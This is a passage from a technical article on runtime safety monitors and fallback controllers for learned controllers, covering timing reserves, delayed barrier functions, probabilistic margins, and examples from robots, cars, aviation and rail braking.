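A fixed reserve suits errors of constant size, such as one lost message. If a lost message delays the response by 0.05 s, the robot's proportional reserve is too small to cover it. For equipment that slows down with age, a proportional reserve is a better fit. If every response takes 20% longer than the bound, the valve needs another 6 s, and a fixed reserve of 0.2 s is far too small. Where both kinds of error can occur, the two reserves can be added, for example 0.05 s plus 20% of R. That gives the robot 0.07 s, the car 0.17 s and the valve 6.05 s.

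Some errors do not depend on the system's response time. If a car brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it has 0.15 s less to act at 20 m/s but only 0.08 s less at 10 m/s. The half rule in process plants ignores such differences because it always sets the reserve equal to the response time.

### Enforcing the margin in every control period

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor repeats the same check in every control period:

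1. It reads the current state and the command that the learned controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state one period later if the machine carries out that command.
3. If the fallback could still recover from the predicted state, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over.

The fallback can take over in step 4 because the current state passed the same check one period earlier. The system never leaves the recoverable set as long as it starts there and the predictions are correct.

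*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to check that the machine will stay in the recoverable set for the next period. The monitor can simulate the machine over that period, which works if the model is accurate and the outcome is certain. It can calculate every state the machine might reach, which allows for disturbances but takes more computing. Or the designer can shrink the recoverable set in advance by the most the state can change in one period, so the monitor only has to check that the current state is inside the smaller set.

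Mehmood and colleagues use the last method. Their monitor switches to the fallback when a safety value h is smaller than its maximum rate of decrease multiplied by the control period. In the braking example, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. At a constant 20 m/s, h falls by 20 m every second, so a monitor that runs every 20 ms needs a margin of 0.4 m.

That would be enough only if the brakes worked instantly. With the remaining 0.58 s of the reaction time and the 0.2 s reserve:

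margin = fastest fall of h × (period + remaining delay + reserve) = 20 × (0.02 + 0.58 + 0.2) = 16 m

The control period accounts for one fortieth of the margin. Without the speed limiter, the learned controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² and reach 21.6 m/s within the 0.8 s. Then h could fall at up to 28.8 m/s, and the margin would need to be 23 m. The limiter lets the learned controller remain in control for another 7 m.

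### One period was not enough on a real robot

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues calculated such a margin for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They simulated the fallback, a simple steering rule, from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the robot moves 0.05 m in each 0.05 s control period, so they set the switching limit at 0.681 − 0.05 = 0.631 m. This allows for the robot's movement but not its rotation, which can reach 0.025 radians in the same period.

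They then tested the monitor with a learned controller that they had deliberately undertrained. On its own, this controller strayed up to 2.75 m from a simulated track with square corners. With the monitor and fallback, the maximum was 0.936 m, which is within the 1 m limit but 0.255 m more than the analysis predicted. This error was five times the margin for the control period. The random paths had not included such sharp corners.

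In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) replaced the sampled simulations with a mathematical proof of which states are recoverable. They kept the 1 m limit and the 0.05 s period, and reversed the main controller's steering to force the fallback to act. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one period ahead kept every run within 0.982 m. They then added wheel slip and sensor noise to the simulation, and later drove a real robot along circular paths.

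| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, real robot | Real robot: takeovers | Real robot: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The proof was correct for its equations, but they left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting 15 periods ahead instead of one works much like adding 0.7 s to the reaction time. Predicting 10 periods ahead seemed to be enough in the realistic simulation but was not enough on the real robot.

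Seventy takeovers without a violation are also limited evidence. If violations were as frequent at 15 periods as at 10, the chance of seeing none would still be about one in five. The smaller deviations are stronger evidence, since the largest stayed 0.32 m inside the limit. Jäger and colleagues propose including the missing effects in the proof, which would be better than lengthening the prediction until the violations stop.

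The monitor's computing time was small relative to the control period. It averaged 0.028 ms over 81,749 cycles, and the maximum, 4.13 ms, was about 8% of the period.

### Barrier functions and delayed commands

A control barrier function, like the one in the robot filter described earlier, corrects commands gradually instead of replacing the controller at a switching limit. It keeps h from becoming negative only if the machine executes the corrected commands immediately.

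A delay breaks this guarantee. Suppose a filter in the braking example lets h fall by at most 2h per second. At 20 m/s, the filter first intervenes when h is 10 m and the obstacle is 43.3 m away. If the brakes respond 0.6 s later, the car is 31.3 m from the obstacle but needs 33.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s even under full braking.

The filter has to check the state in which its command will take effect. It predicts that state from the current one and the commands already on their way to the brakes. In the example, the predicted h falls to 10 m when the obstacle is still 55.3 m away, so the filter intervenes 12 m earlier.

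*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for a car with cruise control. The car approaches a slower one from 105 m behind, its commands take effect after 1.2 s, and it may brake at no more than 1.96 m/s². A filter that checked the current state broke both the distance limit and the braking limit, because it reacted late and then demanded too much braking. With an exact prediction of the future state, the car kept to both limits, and its acceleration was the same as without the delay but 1.2 s later.

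In a simulation by Kiss and colleagues, the car broke the distance limit when its controller predicted the car's state using a delay of 0.6 s instead of the actual 1.2 s. They prevented this by adding a safety term that grows as the car nears the limit. Their proof requires the prediction error to stay below a known bound. It also requires that commands sent but not yet carried out at the start be safe, because the filter cannot change them. The car ahead kept a constant speed in the simulation. If it had braked at 2 m/s² during the 1.2 s delay, the gap would have been 1.4 m shorter than predicted and the closing speed 2.4 m/s higher. Designers therefore still have to allow for other road users separately.

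The filter may not need the exact delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) describes a filter that predicts several steps ahead, assuming the command stays constant. In a simulation with a one-step delay missing from the filter's model, the system stayed within its limits when the prediction extended further than the delay. An upper bound on the delay is therefore enough in this case, and a reaction-time budget provides one. The method covers linear systems, whose response is proportional to the command.

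### Giving control back

If the learned controller regains control as soon as the state is back inside the switching limit, it may cross the limit again in the next period. Rapid switching wears out motors and brakes, and it can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

Mehmood and colleagues set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller. If the fallback takes over when h falls below λ, the learned controller regains control only when h exceeds mλ, where m here is a number of periods. Since h can fall by at most λ per period, the next takeover is at least about m periods away. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the learned controller for some time ahead and return control only if the simulation contains no new takeover. In both designs, the return condition affects performance but not safety, because the monitor can always switch back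 to the fallback.

A simpler method is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the fallback in control for a fixed period after every takeover. For the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues set it to 12.45 s, the longest time the fallback had needed to settle on the path. At the fallback's maximum speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m in that time, most of a 7.5 m straight between two corners. On the square track, the fully trained controller averaged 0.73 m/s alone and 0.49 m/s with the monitor and fallback. However, these speeds alone make the learned controller look better than it was, because without the monitor and fallback it strayed 1.38 m from the path.

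In the 2026 design, the fallback hands back control as soon as the robot enters a region where the proof shows it will settle. When this design supervised a neural network on an urban track, no takeover on the main part of the route lasted longer than 1.05 s. The robot and track were different, so not all of the difference from 12.45 s is due to the new rule.

None of these rules depends on why the fallback had to act. After an emergency stop, the car in the braking example stands 4 m from the obstacle. It has plenty of time left because it isn't moving, so the monitor could return control to a learned controller that still doesn't detect the obstacle. The car would then repeatedly creep forward and stop, a little closer each time. The return rule should also require that the obstacle has gone or that the learned controller now detects it.

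Retraining the network could make takeovers less frequent. In the design by Phan and colleagues, the network keeps proposing commands while the fallback is in charge, and training penalises those that would have made recovery impossible. They compared this method, on a simulated pendulum, with training in which a filter silently replaced each bad command. The networks trained with the filter proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties proposed none. Training a controller with a filter that silently corrects its mistakes can therefore leave it dependent on the filter.

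### An aircraft that steers by camera

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested a monitor and fallback on a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a simple rule steers it towards the centreline. They calculated that the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 s from 25.75% of starting states without the monitor and fallback, and from 14.83% with them.

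Some of the failures had visible causes. In the morning, the network could mistake a side marking for the centreline and steer the aircraft off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this error.

The monitor is another neural network, which classifies each camera image as safe or unsafe. Chakraborty and colleagues trained it on 240,000 images, labelled by whether the aircraft would leave the runway, and used a statistical method to set its alarm threshold. Across five runways, it detected 99.2% of unsafe images and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, which was not in the training data, it classified only about 71% correctly, and nearly all the errors were false alarms.

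The monitor's misses clustered near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where two almost identical images can have different outcomes. If the training labels included a margin that marked safe states just outside the boundary as unsafe, the monitor could confuse neighbouring images and still raise the alarm in time.

The fallback seems to be the weaker part. It reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each unsafe image, which at 25 images a second amounts to braking at 0.25 m/s². Stopping from 5 m/s then takes 20 s and 50 m. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s and 10 s from the edge is also 50 m away, so by the braking formula its time left to act is 50/5 − 5/(2 × 0.25) = 0 s. Braking at 1 m/s² would leave 7.5 s. Even at 0.25 m/s², slowing down rescues some aircraft because the steering rule sets the rate of turn regardless of speed, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly.

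Part of the improvement may also come from the 10 s limit on the analysis. If the alarm is on throughout, the aircraft covers 37.5 m in 10 s instead of 50 m. If the same limit applied to both calculations, some starting states could count as safe only because the aircraft did not reach the edge within 10 s.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tested simulated driving with injected faults, also found that the fallback was the main weakness. It analysed 30 runs that ended in failure. The fallback had taken over in all 30 but could not recover, and late or missing detection contributed to nine of the failures.

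Retraining the taxiing network on its failures made some states worse and reduced the unsafe share by 20%, compared with 42% for the monitor and fallback. Later work on the same task focuses on errors in the camera-based estimates. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates which states are unsafe for a given range of errors and uses the result to choose a better steering rule. A rule that corrects sideways deviations too strongly can drive the aircraft over the edge when the position estimate is wrong. *GUARDIAN* (2026) adds a safety filter against attackers who alter the camera's input, and shows an aircraft without the filter breaking its safety limits under such an attack.

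### Alert times in aviation

Aviation already uses requirements of this form. RTCA DO-365, a US standard from 2017, covers systems that help the remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft avoid other traffic. The safety limit is the loss of "well clear", a volume of airspace around the aircraft that others should stay out of. One version is a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet (670 m) that extends 450 feet above and below the aircraft. If neither aircraft changes course, the pilot receives a corrective alert about 75 s before the predicted loss of well clear and a more urgent warning at about 25 s.

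The pilot has much less than those 25 s to act, because they measure the time to violation. Suppose the uncrewed aircraft flies at 50 m/s, can turn by 3° per second, and meets another aircraft head-on at 100 m/s. The warning comes when they are 4.4 km apart, and the uncrewed aircraft must begin its turn within about 6 s to keep the other outside the 670 m radius. The corrective alert comes at 11.9 km and leaves about 56 s, which is enough time for the pilot to assess the traffic and contact air traffic control. However, this earlier alert requires sensors that can detect the other aircraft from almost 12 km away.

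The choice of limit adds a further margin, since the aircraft in this example would collide 4.5 s after losing well clear. Even so, according to the scope of a later edition of the standard, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, committee members were concerned that equipment without an explicit collision-avoidance function might not be safe enough. They also said they had no formal safety analysis to guide the requirements and no overall performance target from which to derive them. The US Federal Aviation Administration then set up a panel to analyse the risks.

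Automatic ground-collision avoidance works with far shorter margins. The system takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. It doesn't need to wait for a human response, but it should wait as long as it safely can because pilots sometimes fly low on purpose. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) therefore evaluated a NASA system for light aircraft on both protection and nuisance.

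A longer time margin starts the recovery higher but can cause unnecessary takeovers. For example, an aircraft flying at 60 m/s on a 10° descent loses 10.4 m of height every second, and a pull-up at 2 g loses about 6 m more. If the system acts 1 s before the last moment when a pull-up would avoid the ground, it takes over at a height of 16 m. If it acts 10 s before that moment, it takes over at 110 m, unnecessarily overriding a pilot who meant to level off at 50 m.

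### What a large margin costs

Each increase in the time margin moves a design closer to one whose monitor never lets the learned controller act. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* notes that a Simplex system that always uses its safety controller is safe but may never do its job.

A car that detects obstacles 60 m ahead must drive more slowly to keep a larger time margin m. The table shows the highest speed at which the car still has R + m left to act when an obstacle appears, with R = 0.6 s and braking at 6 m/s².

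| Reserve | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 23.5 m/s (84 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | 22.5 m/s (81 km/h) |
| 1 s | 18.9 m/s (68 km/h) |
| 3 s | 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) |

A reserve of 0.2 s reduces speed only slightly, while a reserve of 3 s nearly halves it. Large margins can also reduce safety indirectly if people weaken the protection to avoid needless interventions, as Uber did with its one-second pause before emergency braking.

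A better fallback can let the learned controller stay in charge for longer. In the ideal simulation by Jäger and colleagues, a monitor that could choose between two fallback settings let the robot stray 0.44 m from its path on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for each setting alone. On the real robot, however, the pair of settings caused all three violations at 10 periods. They happened when the monitor switched straight to the faster setting in the middle of a recovery.

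## How uncertainty about the time to violation changes the requirement

A monitor can enforce "time left to act ≥ R + m" exactly only if its numbers are exact. In practice, it estimates the time left from imperfect measurements and an assumption about the brakes, and the reaction time varies between responses. Some designs, such as the one in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), make no allowance for either uncertainty. The fallback in that design takes over when the calculated time remaining falls to one sampling interval, and the safety proof assumes that switching is instant. This works if the calculation is exact, but if it is as likely to be too long as too short, a rule with no reserve acts too late about half the time.

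### A limit on the chance of being late

Let L be the time left to act and R the reaction time itself, which now varies. The fallback comes too late if L is shorter than R, and the requirement limits the chance of this to a small number ε:

P(L < R) ≤ ε

The fallback has to take over before the chance of a late intervention rises above ε. This chance is per intervention, not per hour. If a car needs one intervention per 1,000 hours of driving, ε = 0.001 allows one late intervention per million hours, the same rate Oboril and colleagues set as their target for severe motorway collisions.

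Suppose that L and R are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with means μ_L and μ_R and standard deviations σ_L and σ_R. The reserve L − R is then normal too. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The intervention is late when the reserve is negative:

P(L < R) = Φ( −(μ_L − μ_R) / √(σ_L² + σ_R²) )

Φ is the normal distribution function, as in the model of takeover times. Requiring this to be at most ε gives

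μ_L − μ_R ≥ z × √(σ_L² + σ_R²)

where z is the number of standard deviations below the mean that a normal variable reaches with probability ε. For ε = 0.001, z is 3.09.

In the braking example, suppose the reaction time has a mean of 0.6 s and a standard deviation of 0.1 s, and the time left has a standard deviation of 0.3 s. The standard deviation of the reserve is then √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.316 s, so the mean reserve must be at least 3.09 × 0.316 = 0.98 s and the mean time left at least 1.58 s. When the obstacle is 60 m away, the mean time left is only 1.33 s, and the chance of braking too late is 1%, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the monitor must intervene 0.24 s earlier, at 65 m. If it can't detect obstacles beyond 60 m, the car has to slow down to 19 m/s.

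| Change to the example | Mean time left required |
|---|---|
| None | 1.58 s |
| Reaction time always exactly 0.6 s | 1.53 s |
| Mean reaction time 0.5 s | 1.48 s |
| Standard deviation of time left 0.1 s | 1.04 s |
| ε = 0.01 | 1.34 s |
| ε = 0.000001 | 2.10 s |

Because the variances add, the larger standard deviation dominates. A computer with perfectly consistent timing would reduce the requirement by only 0.05 s, while a better estimate of the time to violation would reduce it by 0.54 s and let the car with 1.33 s continue. The half rule from process plants would require only 1.2 s here and leave a 2.9% chance of being late.

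### Why the time left is rarely normal

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) describes normal distributions as a common choice for modeling uncertain motion in driving. But the time left to act can be far from normally distributed, even when every measurement error is normally distributed.

The 0.3 s could come from errors in the distance d, speed v and braking rate a used in the formula d/v − v/(2a). Near the values in the example, an error of 1 m in the distance changes the result by 0.05 s, an error of 1 m/s in the speed by about 0.23 s, and an error of 1 m/s² in the braking rate by about 0.28 s. Standard deviations of 2 m, 0.2 m/s and 1 m/s² combine to 0.3 s, and most of that comes from the braking rate.

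These rates of change hold only for small errors, because the braking rate is in the denominator. On the slippery road from the first example, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6 cuts the time left by 0.83 s, from 1.33 s to 0.50 s, while braking at 8 m/s² adds only 0.42 s. Suppose the braking rate is normally distributed with a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the monitor acts when the time left, calculated at 6 m/s², is 1.58 s. The chance of being late is then about 1.6%, not 0.1%. For a 0.1% chance, the monitor would have to act when the calculated time left is about 2.4 s.

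*Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (Karjol and Alawneh, 2026) simulates 12,000 emergency stops from about 30 m/s (108 km/h) instead of using the normal formula. Each stop used randomly drawn values for speed, road slope, tyre grip, mass and air resistance, with commanded braking of 6 m/s². The stopping distance, counted from the brake command, averaged 79.2 m with a standard deviation of 12.2 m. A system that braked at exactly the average distance would have hit the obstacle in 47% of the runs. The table compares the simulated distances with those from a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation.

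| Accepted chance of collision | Distance in the simulation | Distance from the normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100.6 m | 99.3 m |
| 1% | 111.1 m | 107.6 m |
| 0.1% | 122.7 m | 117.0 m |

The gap widens as the accepted probability shrinks, because a normal distribution describes the rarest stops worst. The last row of the simulation is a rough estimate because it is based on only 12 runs.

Most of the spread comes from the initial speed, which varied by 2 m/s around its mean. A real car usually measures its own speed more accurately than that, so the distances may be longer than necessary for a given measured speed. However, they are probably too short to account for low grip. A road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration lies almost four standard deviations below the mean grip, so it would turn up about once in 23,000 runs, whereas on an icy morning every stop happens on such a road.

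### If only the mean and variance are known

A designer who doesn't trust any particular distribution can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for all of them. For a reserve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(L < R) ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²)

Setting the right-hand side to ε gives μ ≥ σ × √((1 − ε)/ε). With σ = 0.316 s and ε = 0.001, the mean reserve must be at least 0.316 × 31.6 ≈ 10 s, about ten times the result for a normal distribution.

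| ε | Mean reserve, normal | Mean reserve, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.01 | 0.74 s | 3.1 s |
| 0.001 | 0.98 s | 10 s |
| 0.000001 | 1.50 s | 316 s |

For a reserve of 10 s, the monitor would have to intervene 245 m before the obstacle. With a view of 60 m and the same spread, the car could drive at no more than 5.4 m/s, about 20 km/h.

The bound is so large because one unusual distribution requires it. Suppose a system's reserve is 10.005 s in 999 approaches out of 1,000 and zero in the other one, perhaps because a sensor has frozen. The reserve has a mean of 10 s and a standard deviation of only 0.316 s, and a well-behaved system could have the same two values. If the designer can also establish that the distribution has a single peak, a sharper inequality reduces the 10 s to 6.7 s, which is still too long for most roads. Detecting the frozen sensor separately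 is usually more practical than driving as if it could freeze at any moment.

### Fog, ice and other shared causes

The normal formula adds the variances of L and R because it treats them as independent, but fog can affect both. The monitor may overestimate the distance to an obstacle by 10 m, which at 20 m/s leaves 0.5 s less than estimated. The network may also need three more images to confirm what it has found, which adds 0.3 s to the reaction time. If the monitor still intervenes when it estimates that 1.58 s remain, the chance of being late in fog is 29%. With fog on 2% of approaches, the overall chance of being late is 0.67%, nearly seven times the limit.

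The usual correction for dependence doesn't fix this. If L and R have correlation ρ, the variance of the reserve is σ_L² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Lσ_R. Over all driving, the fog in this example produces a correlation of only about −0.1, because 98% of approaches are clear. The corrected formula gives a 0.2% chance of being late, less than a third of the true figure. Multiplying separate probabilities underestimates the risk even more. If a short time left and a slow reaction each happen once in 100 approaches, the product is 1 in 10,000. But if the same fog causes both, they happen together once in 100.

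An average over all conditions can also hide a much higher risk for some drivers. Suppose 1 road in 100 is slippery and allows only 4 m/s². A monitor that assumes 6 m/s² and acts at 1.58 s is late in 0.4% of all cases, but in 32% of cases on the slippery roads. A driver who lives in the mountains would face the 32% rate all winter. The requirement should therefore hold separately in each condition that the car can recognise.

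Uncertainty can also come from either chance or ignorance. The moment a camera takes its next image varies by chance, and a designer can measure how much. How well a particular car brakes on a particular road is fixed, but the designer may not know it. More test drives reveal it, but they don't average it out, because the car has the same worn brakes at every stop.

The standard deviation is also uncertain. If engineers estimate the 0.316 s from only ten test runs, and the reserve is normally distributed, the multiplier z rises from 3.09 to 4.5 to allow for the small sample, and the required mean reserve rises from 0.98 s to 1.43 s. With 30 runs, the required mean is 1.09 s. This correction accounts only for the number of runs, and no formula can predict behaviour on wet cobbles from runs that all took place on dry asphalt.

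A reasonable compromise is to assume the worst case for what the designer doesn't know and use probability for what varies by chance. In the braking example, the designer could assume 4 m/s² throughout and treat the remaining errors as random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 s for the time left. The car then needs 50 m to brake and 1.04 s before braking starts, so the monitor has to act at 71 m. That distance is 6 m more than the normal formula requires, and it is still enough on the slippery road.

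### Checking many times

So far, ε has applied to a single decision. A monitor that checks every 20 ms makes 180,000 decisions an hour. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 20 s.

The risk of a wrong approval also adds up over repeated checks. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a run can end in a violation only if the design-time proof was wrong or at least one check wrongly approved a command. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability that the proof was wrong plus the sum of the probabilities of a wrong approval at each check. To keep this total below 0.001 over an hour, with equal shares, each check may wrongly approve a command with a probability of about 5.6 in a billion. By the normal formula,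 the mean time left would then have to be 2.4 s instead of 1.58 s.

This sum is often much too cautious. Most checks happen on an empty road and add almost nothing to it, so the designer can assign nearly the whole allowance to close approaches. Errors also persist from one check to the next. If the monitor overestimates how well the brakes work, it does so in all 50 checks in a second, and the risk is closer to that of one wrong decision than of 50. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, address a similar problem. To find an upper bound on the probability of a collision within, say, the next three seconds, they calculate the rate at which the predicted paths *enter* a collision and add it up over that period. The distribution of this rate over time is also the distribution of the time-to-collision, though a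 designer would still have to subtract the braking time to get the time left to act.

For false alarms, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, describe a monitor whose limit holds however often it checks. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that gives an upper bound on the chance of ever leaving the safe set, provided that its value doesn't rise on average. When a network has learned the certificate from data, this condition may fail in use. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every step:

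new score = old score × (1 + λ × change in the certificate's value)

Before each step, the monitor sets λ ≥ 0, in effect betting that the value will rise. If the certificate is valid, these bets don't increase the score on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 1/α during a run is then at most α. A monitor that raises the alarm at a score of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, however many times it checks.

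This protection delays detection. Suppose the certificate's value rises by 0.02 at every step and λ is 5, so the score grows by 10% per step. The score reaches 100, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm limit, after 49 steps. A 0.1% limit raises the threshold to 1,000, which takes 73 steps to reach. At 50 steps a second, the stricter limit delays the alarm by about half a second, and that delay counts against the same reaction-time budget as the computer and the brakes. Cao and colleagues let the designer make alarms early in a run harder to trigger, which keeps the 1% limit, or easier to trigger, which allows more false alarms.

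The limit covers false alarms but not misses, and an alarm means the certificate has lost its statistical support, not that a violation is near. Cao and colleagues tested such monitors with a predefined intervention on a vision-language-action policy and found fewer unsafe runs, with 0.43 ms of added computation per step.

### Worst cases, percentiles and tail averages

The requirement P(L < R) ≤ ε limits how often interventions are late, but not how late they are. In a car, the impact speed rises quickly with the delay. Two cars that are each late once in 1,000 interventions can therefore both satisfy the requirement for ε = 0.001 and yet cause injuries of very different severity.

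A tail average takes this into account because it is the mean of the worst 0.1% of cases, while the percentile only marks where those cases begin. In finance, the percentile is called the value-at-risk and the tail average the conditional value-at-risk. The table applies four methods to the braking example. The times are for braking at 6 m/s², except in the worst case, which combines braking at 4 m/s², a reaction time of 0.9 s and a monitor that overestimates the distance by 6 m.

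| Method | What the designer needs | Time left at takeover | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% percentile | A distribution, here normal | 1.58 s | 65 m |
| Average of the worst 0.1% at least zero | A distribution, here normal | 1.67 s | 67 m |
| Worst case | A firm limit for every error | 2.03 s | 74 m |
| Cantelli's inequality | Mean and variance | 10.6 s | 245 m |

The percentile and the tail average hardly differ for a normal distribution, but they diverge when the tail is long. Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals*, give an example with three cars at a T-junction, one of which doesn't cooperate. The other two can adjust their speeds so that the blue car goes first and the red car last, or the other way round. Lindemann et al. simulated 10,000 runs for each order with random errors in the cars' speeds and calculated how many time steps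 each car could be early or late without breaking the safety rule.

| | Blue car first | Red car first |
|---|---|---|
| Shift that 85% of runs can tolerate | 6 steps | 5 steps |
| 90% of runs | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| 95% of runs | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| 98% of runs | 0 steps | 2 steps |
| Runs that broke the rule | 20 | 1 |

At the 85% level, sending the blue car first looks safer. At 95%, the other order looks safer, because sending the blue car first has a long tail of bad runs and broke the rule 20 times as often. The chosen percentile therefore has to be close to the failure rate that matters, which can require a lot of data. With the statistical bound that Lindemann and colleagues use, a useful upper limit for the 99.9th percentile at 99% confidence would take about 2.6 million runs. Conformal prediction is another way to set such limits from data.

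Ranking plans by distance can also give a different order from ranking them by time. Without speed errors, the cars stayed farther apart when the red car went first, but tolerated larger timing shifts when the blue car did (10 steps against 8). A measure based on the size of a disturbance in the state rather than on time, such as the one in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022), could therefore favour a different plan.

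Worst-case methods have the great advantage of needing no probability distribution, but they have proved hard to use in aviation. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) compares three ways of predicting another aircraft's path. A system can assume the single most likely path, which misses unlikely but dangerous turns. It can plan for the worst case by searching all possible paths for one that leads to a collision, which may produce so many alerts that pilots stop obeying them. Or it can weigh every path by its probability. For a fallback that seldom has to act, such as the stop function of a fenced robot, the worst case is probably still the better choice, because needless stops there waste little besides production time.

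### How timing shifts change the risk

Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas also proved a result that helps when part of the delay is unknown. Take any risk measure R that never rates a worse outcome as less risky, and that rises by exactly c when every outcome gets worse by c. Percentiles and tail averages both qualify. Let θ be the timing shift that a run can tolerate. If the timing of each part of the system may then shift by up to d, in either direction and with any distribution:

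R(−θ after the shifts) ≤ R(−θ before) + d

The tolerance at a given percentile therefore shrinks by at most d. At the T-junction with the blue car first, every run could tolerate 10 steps when there were no errors. With random shifts of up to 8 steps, the result guarantees at least 2 steps of tolerance, and 95% of simulated runs still had at least 4. With shifts of up to 12 steps, there is no guarantee, and 57 of 10,000 runs broke the rule. With the red car first, the error-free tolerance was only 8 steps, and 404 runs broke the rule.

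The same logic applies to the time reserve in the braking example. Suppose a new network link adds between 0 and 0.05 s to the reaction time, and nobody knows how often or in what circumstances. Every percentile of the reserve then falls by at most 0.05 s, so raising the mean time left from 1.58 s to 1.63 s is enough, even if the link is slowest in fog.

The result holds only if the shift has a firm limit, d. If the shift exceeds d with probability p, that probability adds to the chance of failure. The proof covers only constant shifts, not processes that run progressively slower.

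### When it pays to wait

A monitor that waits for another image or radar sweep gets a better estimate, but the obstacle gets closer while it waits. In the braking example, suppose a sweep takes 0.2 s and reduces the standard deviation of the time left from 0.3 to 0.1 s. The learned controller could then stay in charge until 1.04 s, 0.54 s longer.

The monitor does not have 0.54 s to wait for the information. If it waits for the sweep after reaching 1.58 s, the chance of braking too late rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. The new measurement can't undo this increase, because if the obstacle turns out to be closer than expected, the time spent waiting has already been lost. The sweep has to finish by the 1.58 s mark, so it must start at 1.78 s or earlier. Uber's one-second pause to verify a hazard did not meet this requirement, because it began when hardly any time was left.

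Within that limit, the monitor should wait only if the chance of avoiding a needless stop outweighs the added risk of a collision. Suppose the designer considers a collision as bad as 1,000 needless emergency stops, and the danger is as likely to be real as not. At 1.33 s, waiting another 0.1 s raises the chance of being late from 1.0% to 2.3%. The added expected harm is 0.5 × 0.0124 × 1,000, or about six needless stops, and waiting avoids at most half of one on average, so the monitor should brake. At 2 s, the same wait adds expected harm of less than one hundredth of a needless stop, so waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a 1.5% chance that the next image will expose a false alarm.

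Airborne collision avoidance systems make this comparison once a second. Kochenderfer (2010) proposed choosing when to alert by weighing a penalty for alerting against a penalty for a collision. The calculation, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of an encounter, so the penalty for waiting takes into account the option of alerting later. ACAS X, the system that grew out of this work, stores the results in tables. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), ACAS X keeps a probability for each possible position and speed of the other aircraft, weights the penalties in the tables by these probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. Studies found that it reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by 59% and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25% compared with the older system, TCAS II.

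A reduction in both misses and false alarms is strong evidence for using probabilities when both kinds of error are serious. The benefit depends on the model, though. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that assuming pilots always respond in the same way can reduce safety when they don't, so their model uses a probabilistic response instead. The penalties assigned to these errors are also a matter of judgement. If the designer sets the penalty for a collision too low, the monitor will wait too long, so a separate limit ε is a useful safeguard.

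### Train braking at a chosen confidence level

European railways already write a probability into their braking limits. The European Train Control System (ETCS) compares a train's speed and position with a calculated braking curve and applies the emergency brake if the driver doesn't slow down in time. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes how the computer on the train reduces the nominal braking rate to one that it can rely on:

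guaranteed rate = nominal rate × K_dry × (K_wet + M × (1 − K_wet))

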